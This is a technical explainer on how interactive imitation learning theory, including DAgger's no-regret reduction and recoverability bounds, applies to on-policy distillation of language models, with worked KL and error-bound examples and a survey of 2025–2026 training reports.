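# What interactive imitation theory implies for training language models on their own rollouts

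## What does it mean to train a language model on its own rollouts?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, is trained to copy an expert. In the simplest version, the learner trains on recordings of the expert at work. In interactive imitation learning, the learner acts first, and the expert then supplies the right action for each situation the learner reached. Robotics researchers developed the interactive version, and developers of large language models now use a close relative, on-policy distillation (OPD), in which one model writes a text and a second model scores every piece of it.

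The usual argument for OPD is that a model trained only on someone else's text first has to continue from its own mistakes when it is used, and one mistake may lead to the next. A 2011 theorem about an algorithm called DAgger seems to show that training on situations the learner itself produces fixes this problem, and work on language models often cites it. Whether the theorem applies to what developers do depends on the details of the training loop.

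### Writing as a sequence of decisions

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it reads the text so far, assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and draws one. In imitation learning terms, the text so far, or prefix, is the state, and the next token is the action. A complete output is a rollout, or trajectory, and the number of tokens in it is the horizon, H. Horizons can be long. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team allowed up to 38,912 tokens for one answer to a competition mathematics problem.

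In plain text generation, an action only extends the prefix. For an agent, meaning a model that runs commands or searches the web, the next state also includes the outside system's reply. It is often more natural to count an agent's whole turn as one action.

The reward usually comes only at the end, when a grader checks the final answer or runs the tests on a finished program. That single number does not identify which of several thousand tokens caused a failure. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 blog post from Thinking Machines Lab, makes this weakness central to its case against relying on reinforcement learning (RL) alone. Imitation provides a denser signal, namely a teacher's behaviour at every prefix.

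It matters which prefixes the student is trained on. For example, a problem might ask for the price of three boxes at 14 dollars each, plus 5 dollars for delivery. The teacher writes "3 × 14 = 42, and 42 + 5 = 47". The student, a smaller model, sometimes writes "3 × 14 = 52". The teacher never makes this mistake, so the teacher's solutions contain no example of what to write after it.

Offline imitation, which language-model developers call supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the student only on the teacher's solutions. The student may well get better at multiplying, but when it does make a mistake, such as "3 × 14 = 52", it has to continue from a prefix unlike its training data and may go on to write "52 + 5 = 57". In interactive imitation, the student writes its own solution, including any mistakes, and trains on how the teacher would continue from each point. After "3 × 14 = 52", a good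 teacher might favour "wait, that should be 42".

Statisticians call the underlying mismatch covariate shift: the inputs a model meets in use follow a different distribution from its training inputs, while the right response to any given input stays the same. In text generation the student causes the shift itself, since its own earlier tokens make up much of the prefix. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, put the two kinds of imitation into one formula. Leaving out an optional weight on each prefix, the student minimises

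E over s ~ d(μ) of D( q(·|s), π(·|s) )

where s is a prefix, q the teacher's distribution over next tokens, π the student's, and D some measure of disagreement between them. The symbol μ stands for whichever model wrote the prefixes. Offline imitation sets μ to the teacher, OPD sets it to the current student, and nothing else in the formula has to change.

How low the disagreement can go depends on whether the problem is realizable, meaning that some setting of the student's parameters reproduces the teacher's behaviour exactly. If no setting does, the problem is misspecified. This is probably the case when a small student learns from a much larger teacher. It is probably also the case when the teacher has access to an answer key that the student lacks, even if the two are the same network.

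Misspecification makes the choice of D matter. The common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which has two directions:

- forward KL = Σ q(a) ln( q(a) / π(a) ), averaged over the teacher's choices
- reverse KL = Σ π(a) ln( π(a) / q(a) ), averaged over the student's choices

Both measures are zero when the distributions are identical. To see how the measures differ otherwise, suppose there are two correct ways to compute 3 × 14. Method A splits it into 30 + 12, and method B multiplies directly. The teacher uses each method half the time, while the student uses B 99% of the time.

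Forward KL is then 0.5 ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.99), about 1.61. Reverse KL is 0.01 ln(0.01/0.5) + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.5), about 0.64. If the student never produces A, forward KL becomes infinite, while reverse KL rises only to 0.69. If instead the teacher uses B 99% of the time and the student splits evenly, the two values swap, so forward KL is 0.64 and reverse KL is 1.61.

Forward KL mainly penalises a student for leaving out something the teacher does, and reverse KL mainly penalises it for doing something the teacher rarely does. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard names, mode-covering for forward KL and mode-seeking for reverse KL. The direction of the KL is a separate choice from the source of the prefixes, though the two are easy to confuse because OPD usually pairs reverse KL with student prefixes. A trainer with access to both full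 distributions can compute either direction at any prefix, whoever wrote it.

### The two training loops

On-policy distillation, in the form that Thinking Machines Lab published with code, goes as follows.

1. The student receives a batch of prompts and writes a rollout for each.
2. The teacher processes each finished rollout in a single pass, without writing anything, and returns the probability it would have given to every token the student chose.
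3. Each token receives a score, ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability). A token that the student gave 0.6 and the teacher 0.06 scores −2.3. One that the student gave 0.3 and the teacher 0.6 scores +0.69.
4. An RL update makes positively scored tokens more likely and negatively scored ones less likely.
5. The updated student writes new rollouts, and the loop starts again.

The score in step 3 is, on average, the negative of the reverse KL at that prefix. The update credits each token only with its own score and ignores its effect on later tokens. Thinking Machines Lab tried counting later tokens too and saw no improvement. No step needs a final answer, so the loop can also run on unfinished rollouts.

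A variant that uses more compute compares the two models' probabilities over the whole vocabulary at each prefix, instead of only at the token the student sampled. With either method, the student has usually had some training before the loop begins. The Qwen team first trained its students offline on teacher-written responses, and Thinking Machines Lab did the same. Their reason was that reverse KL can only shift probability among responses the student already has some chance of writing.

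The second loop, iterated human feedback, replaces the teacher model with people.

1. The model writes two or more outputs for each prompt.
2. People compare them and pick the better one.
3. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each output y a number r(y) that predicts those picks. The usual rule sets the probability that people prefer y to y′ at 1 / (1 + exp(r(y′) − r(y))), so a lead of 2 points means an 88% chance of winning.
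4. RL trains the language model to write outputs with high r, normally with a penalty for drifting far from where it began.
5. The updated model writes new outputs, people compare those, and the developers refit the reward model.

Step 5 makes the loop interactive. If a developer collects comparisons once and then runs RL for a long time, the model trains on its own rollouts, but the reward is based on human judgements of an older model's outputs. The reward model is then subject to its own covariate shift. The feedback also differs from a teacher's, because a comparison of whole outputs does not show what the model should have written at any particular prefix.

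Recent training recipes still use human comparisons, though some rely on them less than before. The Qwen team trained a reward model on human preference data for open-ended requests that have no reference answer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a late stage of DeepSeek R1's training that combines preference reward models with automatically checked reasoning problems. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company DeepSeek dropped preference reward models for its next generation. Instead, the language model itself grades outputs against written rubrics, and the developers needed only a small set of human annotations.

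### Where the idea came from

Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published DAgger in 2011. Their algorithm runs the learner, asks the expert for the right action in every state the learner visited, adds the answers to a growing dataset, retrains, and repeats. They also proved a guarantee on how fast errors add up over the horizon. Researchers working on text generation called the same mismatch exposure bias, because a model trained only on correct prefixes never sees its own. In 2015 Samy Bengio and colleagues proposed scheduled sampling, which feeds some of the model's own tokens back to it during training. In 2020 Alexander Lin and colleagues explicitly applied imitation learning to distilling text generators, with the teacher model as DAgger's expert. Two methods from 2023 applied the idea to large language models. GKD, by Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues, lets the trainer vary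 both the share of student-written text and the divergence. MiniLLM, by Yuxian Gu and colleagues, minimises reverse KL over whole sequences, so it does account for a token's effect on later prefixes. In 2025 the Thinking Machines Lab post presented a simple recipe for the practice and made it widely known, citing DAgger as an inspiration. In its main experiment, a student that scored 60% on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest after offline training reached 70% in about 150 steps of OPD.

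### Which released models use it

Jiang and colleagues name Qwen3, DeepSeek-V4, MiMo-V2 and GLM-5 as releases with an OPD stage. The developers' own reports confirm this, though in Qwen3, the earliest of the four, only the six smaller models went through OPD, with one of two larger Qwen3 models as teacher. The flagships followed a four-stage pipeline of SFT and RL. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same arrangement for the lightweight models of a family that also handles images.

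Much of OPD's appeal is that it takes less compute than RL. In figures that Thinking Machines Lab quotes from the Qwen team, RL raised a student's AIME 2024 score from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while OPD raised it from the same starting point to 74.4% in 1,800. Because both methods train on student-written prefixes, the comparison is good evidence for having a teacher score every token but hardly any evidence about the prefixes.

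In 2026, developers began using OPD to combine the skills of several models and to recover skills lost during training. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from Xiaomi, describes a three-stage recipe. The developers fine-tune a general model, use RL to train a separate specialist for each domain, and then use OPD to transfer the specialists' skills to one student, choosing the teacher according to the prompt. DeepSeek-V4's developers entirely replaced a stage of RL on mixed tasks with this kind of merging, though they still used RL to train the specialists. *GLM-5* (2026) explains that training for one goal after another had eroded the model's earlier skills, so the last stage uses checkpoints from previous stages as teachers to recover them. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) calls such a teacher "a memory of a previous training stage".

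Merging specialists has since become common. It appears in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), *Motif 3* (2026), *InfiX-V1* (2026) and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes two models, only one of which has a merging stage.

| Report | Teachers | Compared at each prefix |
|---|---|---|
| *Qwen3 Technical Report* | a larger model of the same family | teacher's and student's logits |
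| *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* | domain specialists, or the student's own starting point | the sampled token |
| *GLM-5* | checkpoints from earlier stages | the sampled token |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | more than ten specialists | the full vocabulary |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | domain specialists, in two rounds | the sampled token |
| *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* | twelve specialists | the full vocabulary |
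| *Motif 3* | seven specialists | the sampled token |
| *InfiX-V1* | domain specialists | the full vocabulary |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | two specialists | the full vocabulary |

Developers disagree about the last column. The DeepSeek team found that scoring only the sampled token produces noisy gradients and often makes training unstable. The Motif team had a full-vocabulary version available but chose not to use it.

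Xiaomi's developers published the most useful before-and-after scores. On SWE-Bench Verified, which tests repairing real software, the student rose from 67.8 to 73.4, while the best teacher scored 74.2. On BrowseComp, which tests web research, the student rose only from 42.5 to 45.4, while the best teacher scored 51.7. The student beat its best teacher on eight of twelve benchmarks, so the report's claim that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance in every domain is too strong. The eight wins may not reflect better imitation, because Xiaomi's method by default adds a reward for correct outcomes to the teacher's scores, and that reward can lift a student above its teacher.

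By September 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) described supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation as the standard paradigm, and credited essentially all of its gains to better data and training environments. The companies discussed here all publish their training recipes, and it is hard to know how common on-policy distillation is elsewhere.

The stated reason for training a model on its own rollouts has changed less than how the method is used. The Solar team still argues that offline training does not help a student in the "error-compounded states its own sampling drifts into", which is nearly the same argument as DAgger's. But DAgger has one expert and a learner that drifts away from it, whereas a 2026 pipeline may have a dozen teachers, each trained for one domain and each scoring text that a different model wrote.

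## What does the no-regret reduction prove, and what does it assume?

In learning theory, a reduction is a proof that a solution to one problem gives a solution to another. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) reduced imitation learning to online learning, in which a program repeatedly makes a choice, finds out how bad it was, and adjusts. They first bounded the damage that a learner's mistakes can do, then showed how to find a learner that makes few of them.

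A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The learner makes H decisions, each with a cost between 0 and 1, so the total cost of a rollout is at most H. J(π) is the expected total cost of policy π, and π* is the expert's policy. The learner doesn't observe the costs, only the action the expert would have chosen, and ε is the rate at which the learner chooses a different one. For simplicity, we assume the expert always chooses the same action in the same state.

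### The offline bound

Suppose a learner trained on the expert's rollouts disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states in such rollouts. Start the learner and the expert in the same state and let them face the same chance events. Until they first disagree, they pass through identical states. There are H decisions, so the probability that they ever part is at most Hε. Once they part, the learner can lose at most H. Therefore

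J(π) ≤ J(π*) + H²ε

The bound is quadratic in H because the learner can make a mistake at any of H steps, and each mistake can affect all the steps that remain. Ross and Bagnell published this bound in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), a year before DAgger.

If H = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, the learner agrees with the expert 99.9% of the time, but the bound is 1,000, which allows for an error at every step. Whether the loss can get that large depends on where the errors fall. Because ε is an average over steps, all the disagreement could occur at the first decision. In an example from Harvard lecture slides, a wrong first move leads to a state that never appears in the training data, and the learner earns nothing from then on. The loss is εH(H−1), or 999 here.

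Errors do less harm when they are spread evenly. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal version of the argument by summing over the time of the first error and assuming the learner never recovers from it. With the same numbers, the sum is about 368.

Ross and colleagues also cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen that is closer to text generation. A model learns to predict the next item of a sequence from the correct previous item, and then has to work from its own previous item instead. Its expected number of mistakes is

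H/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(H+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2

which is about 284 here. The formula fits a sequence of yes-or-no items in which one slip puts the learner on the wrong side, where it stays until a second slip happens to put it right. In a very long sequence, about half the items are wrong.

These calculations take the disagreement rate as given and don't account for how much data the learner needs to reach it. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that offline training with the logarithmic loss, the usual loss for language models, can remove the extra factor of H when the learner's class contains the expert.

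### The interactive bound

Now let ε be the disagreement rate in the states the learner itself reaches. The proof replaces the learner with the expert one step at a time. For a rollout of three steps, write LLE for a rollout in which the learner takes two steps and the expert takes the last. Then

J(LLL) − J(EEE) = [J(LLL) − J(LLE)] + [J(LLE) − J(LEE)] + [J(LEE) − J(EEE)]

The two rollouts in each bracket differ only in who chooses the action at one step. In the middle bracket, the learner takes the first step in both rollouts and the expert takes the third, so only the second step differs. If the learner and the expert agree there, the difference is zero. If they disagree, the difference is how much worse the rollout goes when the learner takes one wrong action and the expert then takes over.

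Call the largest such cost μ, the recoverability constant. (It has nothing to do with the μ in Song and Zheng's formula, which stood for the source of the prefixes.) Each bracket is at most μ times the probability that the learner disagrees with the expert at that step, and over H steps these probabilities add up to Hε. Therefore

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + μHε

Let Q*(s, a) be the expected cost of taking action a in state s and then following the expert. Then μ is the largest value of Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, π*(s)). The sum of the bracketed terms, known as the performance difference lemma, is exact. The inequality comes only from replacing the actual cost of each mistake with μ.

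With H = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, the learner disagrees with the expert once per rollout on average, so the bound is μ. It is 1 if μ = 1 and 1,000 if μ = H.

The two bounds don't show that interaction cuts the damage from 1,000 to 1, because ε is the error rate in the expert's states in one bound and in the learner's own states in the other. In Kääriäinen's example, the learner errs 0.1% of the time after correct items but gets 28.4% of the items wrong when it works from its own. If cost is the number of wrong items and the expert always names the correct one, then μ = 1, and the interactive bound is 1,000 × 0.284, which is again 284. Interaction reduces the damage only if training achieves a low ε in the learner's own states.

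### When is a mistake cheap?

Ross and colleagues describe two cases in which μ is small. In the first, the cost counts disagreements with the expert, so μ is at most 1 because the expert never disagrees with itself after taking over. In the second, the expert recovers from a wrong action within a few steps, returning to roughly the states it would have been in anyway, so the action adds cost only during those steps.

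*DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL* (Duisterhof, Truong and Agrawal, 2025), a set of lecture notes from Bagnell's course at Carnegie Mellon, compares walking across a flat field with walking along a mountain ridge. The walker may misstep equally often in both places, but on the ridge one misstep can be fatal. A software agent that deletes the only copy of a file has made a similarly irreversible mistake.

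Offline training can still perform poorly when μ is small. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) compares three small problems, in which the expert can recover from a mistake in one step, in k steps, or never. Even with one-step recovery, offline imitation can lose on the order of H²ε, because the learner never saw the expert recover. DAgger loses on the order of kHε when recovery takes k steps. When recovery is impossible, every method the paper considers can lose H²ε.

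Later papers define μ in slightly different ways:

- Ross and colleagues, who write u for μ and T for H, take the largest cost over states the learner can actually reach.
- Foster and colleagues take it over all states and cap it at R, the largest total reward a rollout can earn.
- Li and Zhang (2022), in *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification*, also limit how much a departure from the expert can gain.
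- Li and Zhang (2024), in *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning*, measure the cost relative to the size of the error, so a steering error of one degree may cost at most μ times one degree.
- *Of Moments and Matching* (2021) treats recoverability as a property of the expert together with the set of cost functions under consideration.

Because μ is capped at R, it can't exceed 1 when a language model's only reward is 1 for a correct final answer. This cap doesn't make the guarantee more useful, since the whole task is also worth only 1. The offline bound becomes RHε and the interactive bound μHε. If one wrong token can turn a certain pass into a certain fail, then μ = R = 1 and the two bounds are equal. The interactive bound is substantially better when μ is small compared with R.

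A more recent definition does not use the worst case. *Not Every Divergence Should Be Suppressed* (2026), on OPD, calls an error recoverable if the teacher, with the same budget, is more likely to finish the task by continuing from the error than by going back to before it. Recoverability in this sense can vary from one prefix to the next, whereas μ is one number for the whole problem.

### The algorithm

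The interactive bound requires a learner that rarely disagrees with the expert in the states the learner itself reaches. But any change to the learner also changes those states, so there is no fixed dataset to train on. An earlier method, forward training, solves this by training a separate policy for each step. It trains the first policy, runs it to collect the states it reaches, trains the second policy on those states, and so on. This achieves the μHε bound, but a task of 1,000 steps needs 1,000 policies, and training can't stop early.

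DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, trains a single policy:

```
D = empty dataset
π_1 = any policy in the class
for i = 1 to N:
    collect rollouts, at each step taking the expert's action
        with probability β_i and π_i's action otherwise
    ask the expert for π*(s) at every state s visited
    add all the pairs (s, π*(s)) to D
    π_(i+1) = the policy in the class that best fits D
return the best of the policies on validation rollouts
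```

The simplest version sets β to 1 in the first round and 0 afterwards. The first round is ordinary offline imitation, and in every later round the learner acts and the expert only supplies labels.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game with a human expert. The offline learner did not improve with more data, because the expert's laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. After 15 rounds of about 1,000 labels each, DAgger's policy never fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the offline learner often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the data contained no examples of getting free.

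The paper's third experiment, on handwriting recognition, resembles text generation more closely, because the program reads a word letter by letter and uses its previous guess as an input. Accuracy was 82% without the previous letter as an input, 83.6% after training with correct previous letters, and 85.5% with DAgger. DAgger's gain over training with correct letters was small, at 1.9 points. Only a small part of the program's input depended on its own guesses, whereas most of the prefix in a long language model answer is the model's own output.

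### Why the algorithm works

In online learning, a program picks a policy π_i in each round i and then incurs a loss ℓ_i(π_i). The loss function may change between rounds in any way, even adversarially. One natural strategy, Follow-The-Leader, picks the policy with the lowest total loss over all previous rounds.

DAgger is Follow-The-Leader with a particular choice of loss. Let ℓ_i(π) be the average loss of π, compared with the expert, in the states that π_i visited. Refitting the policy to the whole dataset then means picking the leader. And ℓ_i(π_i), the loss that the program pays, is exactly the loss of a policy in its own states, which is what the interactive bound needs. (This takes the simple version in which the expert doesn't act after the first round.)

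Average regret compares what the program paid with what the best single policy would have paid in the same rounds:

γ_N = (1/N) Σ ℓ_i(π_i) − min over π of (1/N) Σ ℓ_i(π)

Suppose the losses in three rounds are 0.30, 0.06 and 0.03, an average of 0.13. If the best fixed policy would have averaged 0.02 in the same states, the average regret, γ_N, is 0.11. An algorithm is no-regret if γ_N goes to zero as the number of rounds, N, grows.

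Write ε_N for the loss of the best fixed policy, 0.02 in this example. The policies' average loss in their own states is ε_N + γ_N, and at least one policy must do as well as the average. If the loss is at least as large as the disagreement rate, the interactive bound applies to that policy:

J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + μH(ε_N + γ_N)

It remains to make μHγ_N small. If the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as steeply as some parabola, the regret of Follow-The-Leader shrinks roughly as 1/N. About μH rounds, up to logarithmic factors, therefore reduce μHγ_N to a constant. This gives the DAgger theorem. With unlimited rollouts in each round, after about μH rounds some policy in the sequence satisfies

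J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + μHε_N + O(1)

where O(1) is a constant that does not grow with H.

Using only m rollouts per round adds a sampling error that shrinks as 1/√(mN). Keeping μH times that error constant takes about μ²H² rollouts in total, and about as many rounds if m is small. For H = 1,000 and μ = 1, the theorem requires about a thousand rounds with unlimited samples, or a million with a few samples each. For μ = 10, it requires about ten thousand or a hundred million. These are worst-case counts and shouldn't be used to decide how many rounds to run in practice. Ross and colleagues ran 20 rounds in their experiments and thought a finer analysis might reduce the sampling requirement to nearly linear in H.

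The proof depends on convexity. Suppose the class contains only two policies, and each leads to states that it handles badly and the other handles well. Whichever policy the learner picks, it errs in the states it reaches, while the better fixed choice would have erred there in at most half the rounds, so the learner's average regret never shrinks to zero. Li and Zhang proved in 2022 that on some problems this happens to every learner that must pick one policy from the class each round. Their remedy is to let the learner mix policies, drawing one at random at each state, which makes the loss a linear function of the mixing weights.

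The theorem also does not cover the last policy in the sequence, which is the one most people would use. It applies to the best policy, or to one picked at random and kept for the whole rollout. The average loss over 1,000 rounds can be 0.001 even if the final policy errs at every step. In practice, though, the last policy often works well. *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (2018) identifies a stability constant that must be below 1 to guarantee that the sequence of policies converges, and shows that regularization, a penalty that restrains the updates, can restore stability.

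### Value labels instead of action labels

DAgger counts every disagreement with the expert equally. Suppose policy X makes ten mistakes per rollout that each lower the reward by 1, and policy Y makes one mistake that lowers it by 500. Y is the better imitator by action labels because it disagrees with the expert less often. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) gives the example of a learner that drives a car straight off a cliff. The expert may then become easy to imitate, because it would also just go straight from then on.

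Their algorithm, AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), replaces the expert's action with the cost of the learner's options.

1. Run the current learner up to a randomly chosen step t.
2. Take some exploratory action a in the state s it has reached.
3. Let the expert finish the rollout, and record the total cost from step t onwards. This is an estimate of Q*(s, a).
4. Add the result to the dataset, and retrain the learner to pick actions with low estimated cost.

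For policies X and Y, the totals are now 10 and 500, so training favours X. The guarantee becomes

J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + H(ε_class + ε_regret)

plus a term that vanishes with more rounds. Here ε_class is the average extra cost of the best policy in the class, judged by the expert's values, and ε_regret is the average regret. The constant μ no longer multiplies the error, because the loss already includes the price of each mistake. An unrecoverable mistake is as expensive as before, but the training signal now shows it. The 2022 framework of Li and Zhang covers both kinds of label, and in it the value-based loss of a policy is never more than μ times its disagreement rate.

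However, AggreVaTe may need a whole rollout to get one value label, while DAgger gets H labels from each rollout. If AggreVaTe explores actions uniformly and fits the costs by regression, its finite-data guarantee also contains a factor of 2√|A|, where |A| is the number of possible actions. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that factor is over 600. Ross and Bagnell suggest using DAgger to get a reasonable policy and AggreVaTe only to refine it.

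AggreVaTe can also teach the learner to choose actions that work well for the expert but not for the learner. Its labels give the cost of an action if the expert takes over afterward, but once trained, the learner has to carry on alone. Ross and Bagnell describe an expert driver who takes a short road between two cliffs. The learner can't drive that road safely, though it could manage a longer one. Since the short road has a lower cost when the expert drives, training on these labels teaches the learner to take it.

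Li and Zhang proved this in 2024 and illustrated it with skiing. One policy takes the easy slope at a total cost of 1. The other follows the expert onto the fast slope and then fails, at a total cost of H − 1, or 999 when H = 1,000. The second policy imitates the expert better at the start and no worse later, so every no-regret sequence drawn from these two policies settles on it, whether the labels are actions or values. The theorem still holds because a single disagreement can incur a cost of 999, which makes μ very large. The theorem bounds the gap between the learner and the expert, but it does not guarantee that the learner finds the best policy available to it.

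*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) tries to get some of the benefit of value labels without collecting them. In its algorithm, OVI, the expert supplies only actions, and the learner searches for a policy that would do well under every value function consistent with its assumptions. The learner has to be able to represent the expert's value function, but it doesn't need to be able to represent the expert's policy. In control tasks with an expert network 64 units wide, OVI outperformed DAgger, with the largest gains when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. The theoretical guarantee requires a number of expert queries that grows at least as fast as the fifth power of H.

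### The assumptions

For DAgger's guarantee to be both valid and useful, six things have to hold.

1. The loss is bounded and strongly convex, and it is at least as large as the disagreement rate. The disagreement rate itself jumps between values and isn't convex, so implementers train on a smooth substitute. Li and Zhang warn in the 2022 paper that in misspecified problems the policy that minimises the substitute may not be the one that minimises disagreement.

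2. The update has no regret. Refitting to all the data collected so far qualifies if assumption 1 holds, and so does any other no-regret method. Refitting only to the newest batch does not qualify in general.

3. Some single policy in the class has a low loss over all the states visited during training, so that ε_N is small. If the class contains a deterministic expert, ε_N can be zero. Otherwise, as Li and Zhang point out in the 2024 paper, it depends on where the learner goes during the run, so it is hard to control in advance.

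4. The expert can answer at every state the learner visits, including states the expert would never have entered. In the kart experiment, this meant giving the right joystick position for images from a drive that someone else was steering badly.

5. The visible state contains what the expert needs to make its decision. Mario's expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future, while the learner saw only features of the screen and its own recent actions. The proof survives such a gap, since Ross and Bagnell note that their derivations don't require full observability. But if two situations look identical to the learner and call for different actions, no policy can get both right, and ε_N stays high.

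6. The recoverability constant μ is small compared with the total cost at stake. If μ = H, the guarantee returns to H²ε, even when the other five assumptions hold.

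## Does on-policy distillation satisfy the assumptions of the reduction?

On-policy distillation (OPD), like DAgger, trains the learner in states it reached itself, but it differs from DAgger in most other ways, including the data used for each update, the expert's answer and the loss. OPD therefore meets only some of the six assumptions, though a few of the apparent violations are harmless.

Versions of OPD also differ in how much of the teacher's output they use. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard et al., 2023) treats the teacher as the interactive expert in DAgger. Its method, GKD, uses the teacher's whole distribution over next tokens, while the loop that Thinking Machines Lab published uses only the teacher's probability for the sampled token.

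| | DAgger | GKD | Sampled-token OPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data behind each update | all rollouts so far | newest batch, student-written or from a fixed dataset | newest batch |
| Teacher's answer at a prefix | one action | full distribution | probability of the student's token |
| Loss | strongly convex, at least the disagreement rate | forward KL, reverse KL or a blend | reverse KL |
| Update | refit to the dataset | gradient step | gradient step |

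On-policy distillation trains on only the newest batch, but each update is a small step from the current weights, which still reflect the earlier batches. If the loss were convex, this would be online gradient descent, a standard no-regret algorithm, and the reduction's no-regret assumption would hold. Refitting the model to the newest batch each time, by contrast, can have high regret.

OPD's gradient also omits how changing the student changes the prefixes it will write. Agarwal and colleagues leave this effect out to keep training stable and computationally efficient. The reduction leaves it out too, since DAgger's loss in each round compares policies on a fixed set of states.

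On-policy distillation (OPD) doesn't satisfy the convexity assumption. Both directions of KL are convex in the student's next-token probabilities, but a neural network computes those probabilities from its weights, and the loss isn't convex in the weights. Forward KL is convex in the logits, the numbers the network's last layer outputs for each token, but reverse KL is not. As a student becomes certain of a wrong token, reverse KL levels off at ln(1/q), where q is the teacher's probability for that token, and the gradient shrinks towards zero. The DAgger theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that OPD will reach a low loss, though OPD may still reach one, as neural networks often do in ordinary training.

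### What does a low reverse KL guarantee?

Suppose training succeeds, and a developer runs the finished student on fresh prompts and measures an average reverse KL of 0.0002 nats per token (a nat is the unit of KL with natural logarithms). Rollouts have 1,000 tokens and earn a final reward between 0 and 1. The developer doesn't need an online-learning argument, because they have measured the loss on states the student itself visits. They only need to convert KL into reward.

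For a teacher that samples its tokens, the natural disagreement rate is the total variation distance (TV), which is half the sum of |π(a) − q(a)| over all tokens. If the student and teacher are sampled jointly so that they agree as often as possible, TV is the probability that they pick different tokens. DAgger requires the loss to be at least as large as the disagreement rate, and KL does not satisfy this because it can be far below TV when it is small. Pinsker's inequality gives the weaker bound TV ≤ √(KL/2).

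The first way to use it follows the proof of the interactive bound.

1. By Pinsker's inequality, the average TV per token is at most √(0.0002/2) = 0.01.
2. Each disagreement costs at most μ, which here is the largest change in expected reward from swapping one token for another and letting the teacher finish.
3. Over 1,000 tokens, the student loses at most 1,000 × 0.01 × μ = 10μ.

The second way treats the whole rollout as a single choice. A rollout's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the per-token KL divergences add up too. The reverse KL between the student's and the teacher's distributions over whole rollouts is 1,000 × 0.0002 = 0.2. Applying Pinsker's inequality once gives a TV of at most √(0.2/2), or about 0.32. The student's expected reward is then within 0.32 of the teacher's, whatever μ is.

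If κ is the KL per token and R is the largest total reward, the step-by-step bound is μH√(κ/2) and the whole-rollout bound is R√(Hκ/2). The step-by-step bound is tighter when μ is below R/√H. With H = 1,000 and R = 1, μ would have to be below 0.032, so no single token could change the chance of success by more than about three percentage points. One pivotal digit in a calculation can violate that condition, so the whole-rollout bound is usually tighter when the reward is for the final answer. If the reward is instead one point per correct step, R = 1,000 and the step-by-step bound is tighter for any μ below about 32.

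The step-by-step bound is also tighter when the disagreement is concentrated in a few tokens. If all 0.2 nats fall on one token, the sum of the square roots is 0.32 instead of 10, so the bound is 0.32μ.

We can sharpen the whole-rollout bound when the reward is pass or fail. Reducing each rollout to its grade cannot increase the KL, so the KL between the student's and teacher's pass rates is also at most 0.2. If the teacher passes 90% of the time, the student must pass at least about 67% of the time, whereas Pinsker's inequality alone gives 58%.

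However, the guarantee is already empty at 0.002 nats per token. Over 1,000 tokens the total is 2 nats, and Pinsker's inequality then bounds the total variation distance by 1, which is its maximum possible value. The total is also more useful to monitor than the average. If a student accumulates 5 nats of divergence while entering a repetitive loop and then agrees with the teacher for 10,000 tokens of repetition, the average is only 0.0005 nats per token.

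This calculation requires the KL to average over next tokens drawn from the same model that generated the prefixes. Reverse KL on student prefixes meets this condition, and so does forward KL on teacher prefixes. The per-token terms of forward KL on student prefixes, which GKD often uses, don't sum to a KL between whole rollouts, so Pinsker's inequality applies to them only token by token.

### What does the per-token update leave out?

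If the KL between whole rollouts gives the better guarantee, it would be natural to train on it directly. Let r_t = ln π(y_t) − ln q(y_t) be the log-ratio at token t, given the prefix before it. The whole-rollout KL is the expected sum of these log-ratios, and its gradient is

E Σ_t ( r_t + r_(t+1) + … + r_H ) ∇ ln π(y_t)

Each token's term in the gradient includes its own log-ratio, r_t, and all later ones, because the token affects the later prefixes. Earlier log-ratios drop out because ∇ ln π(y_t) averages to zero over the student's choices at a fixed prefix. The usual per-token update keeps r_t and drops the later log-ratios. *GR-OPD* (2026) notes in its derivation that *MiniLLM* (2023) had already separated the immediate term from the later ones.

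A two-token rollout shows how the per-token update differs from the full gradient. The student and the teacher both start with A or B with equal probability. After A the student matches the teacher perfectly, but after B its KL from the teacher can't fall below 0.8 nats. The per-token update leaves the first token's probabilities unchanged because the models already agree on them, so the total KL stays at 0.4 nats. The full gradient moves the student towards A until it starts with A about 69% of the time, which lowers the total to 0.32 nats.

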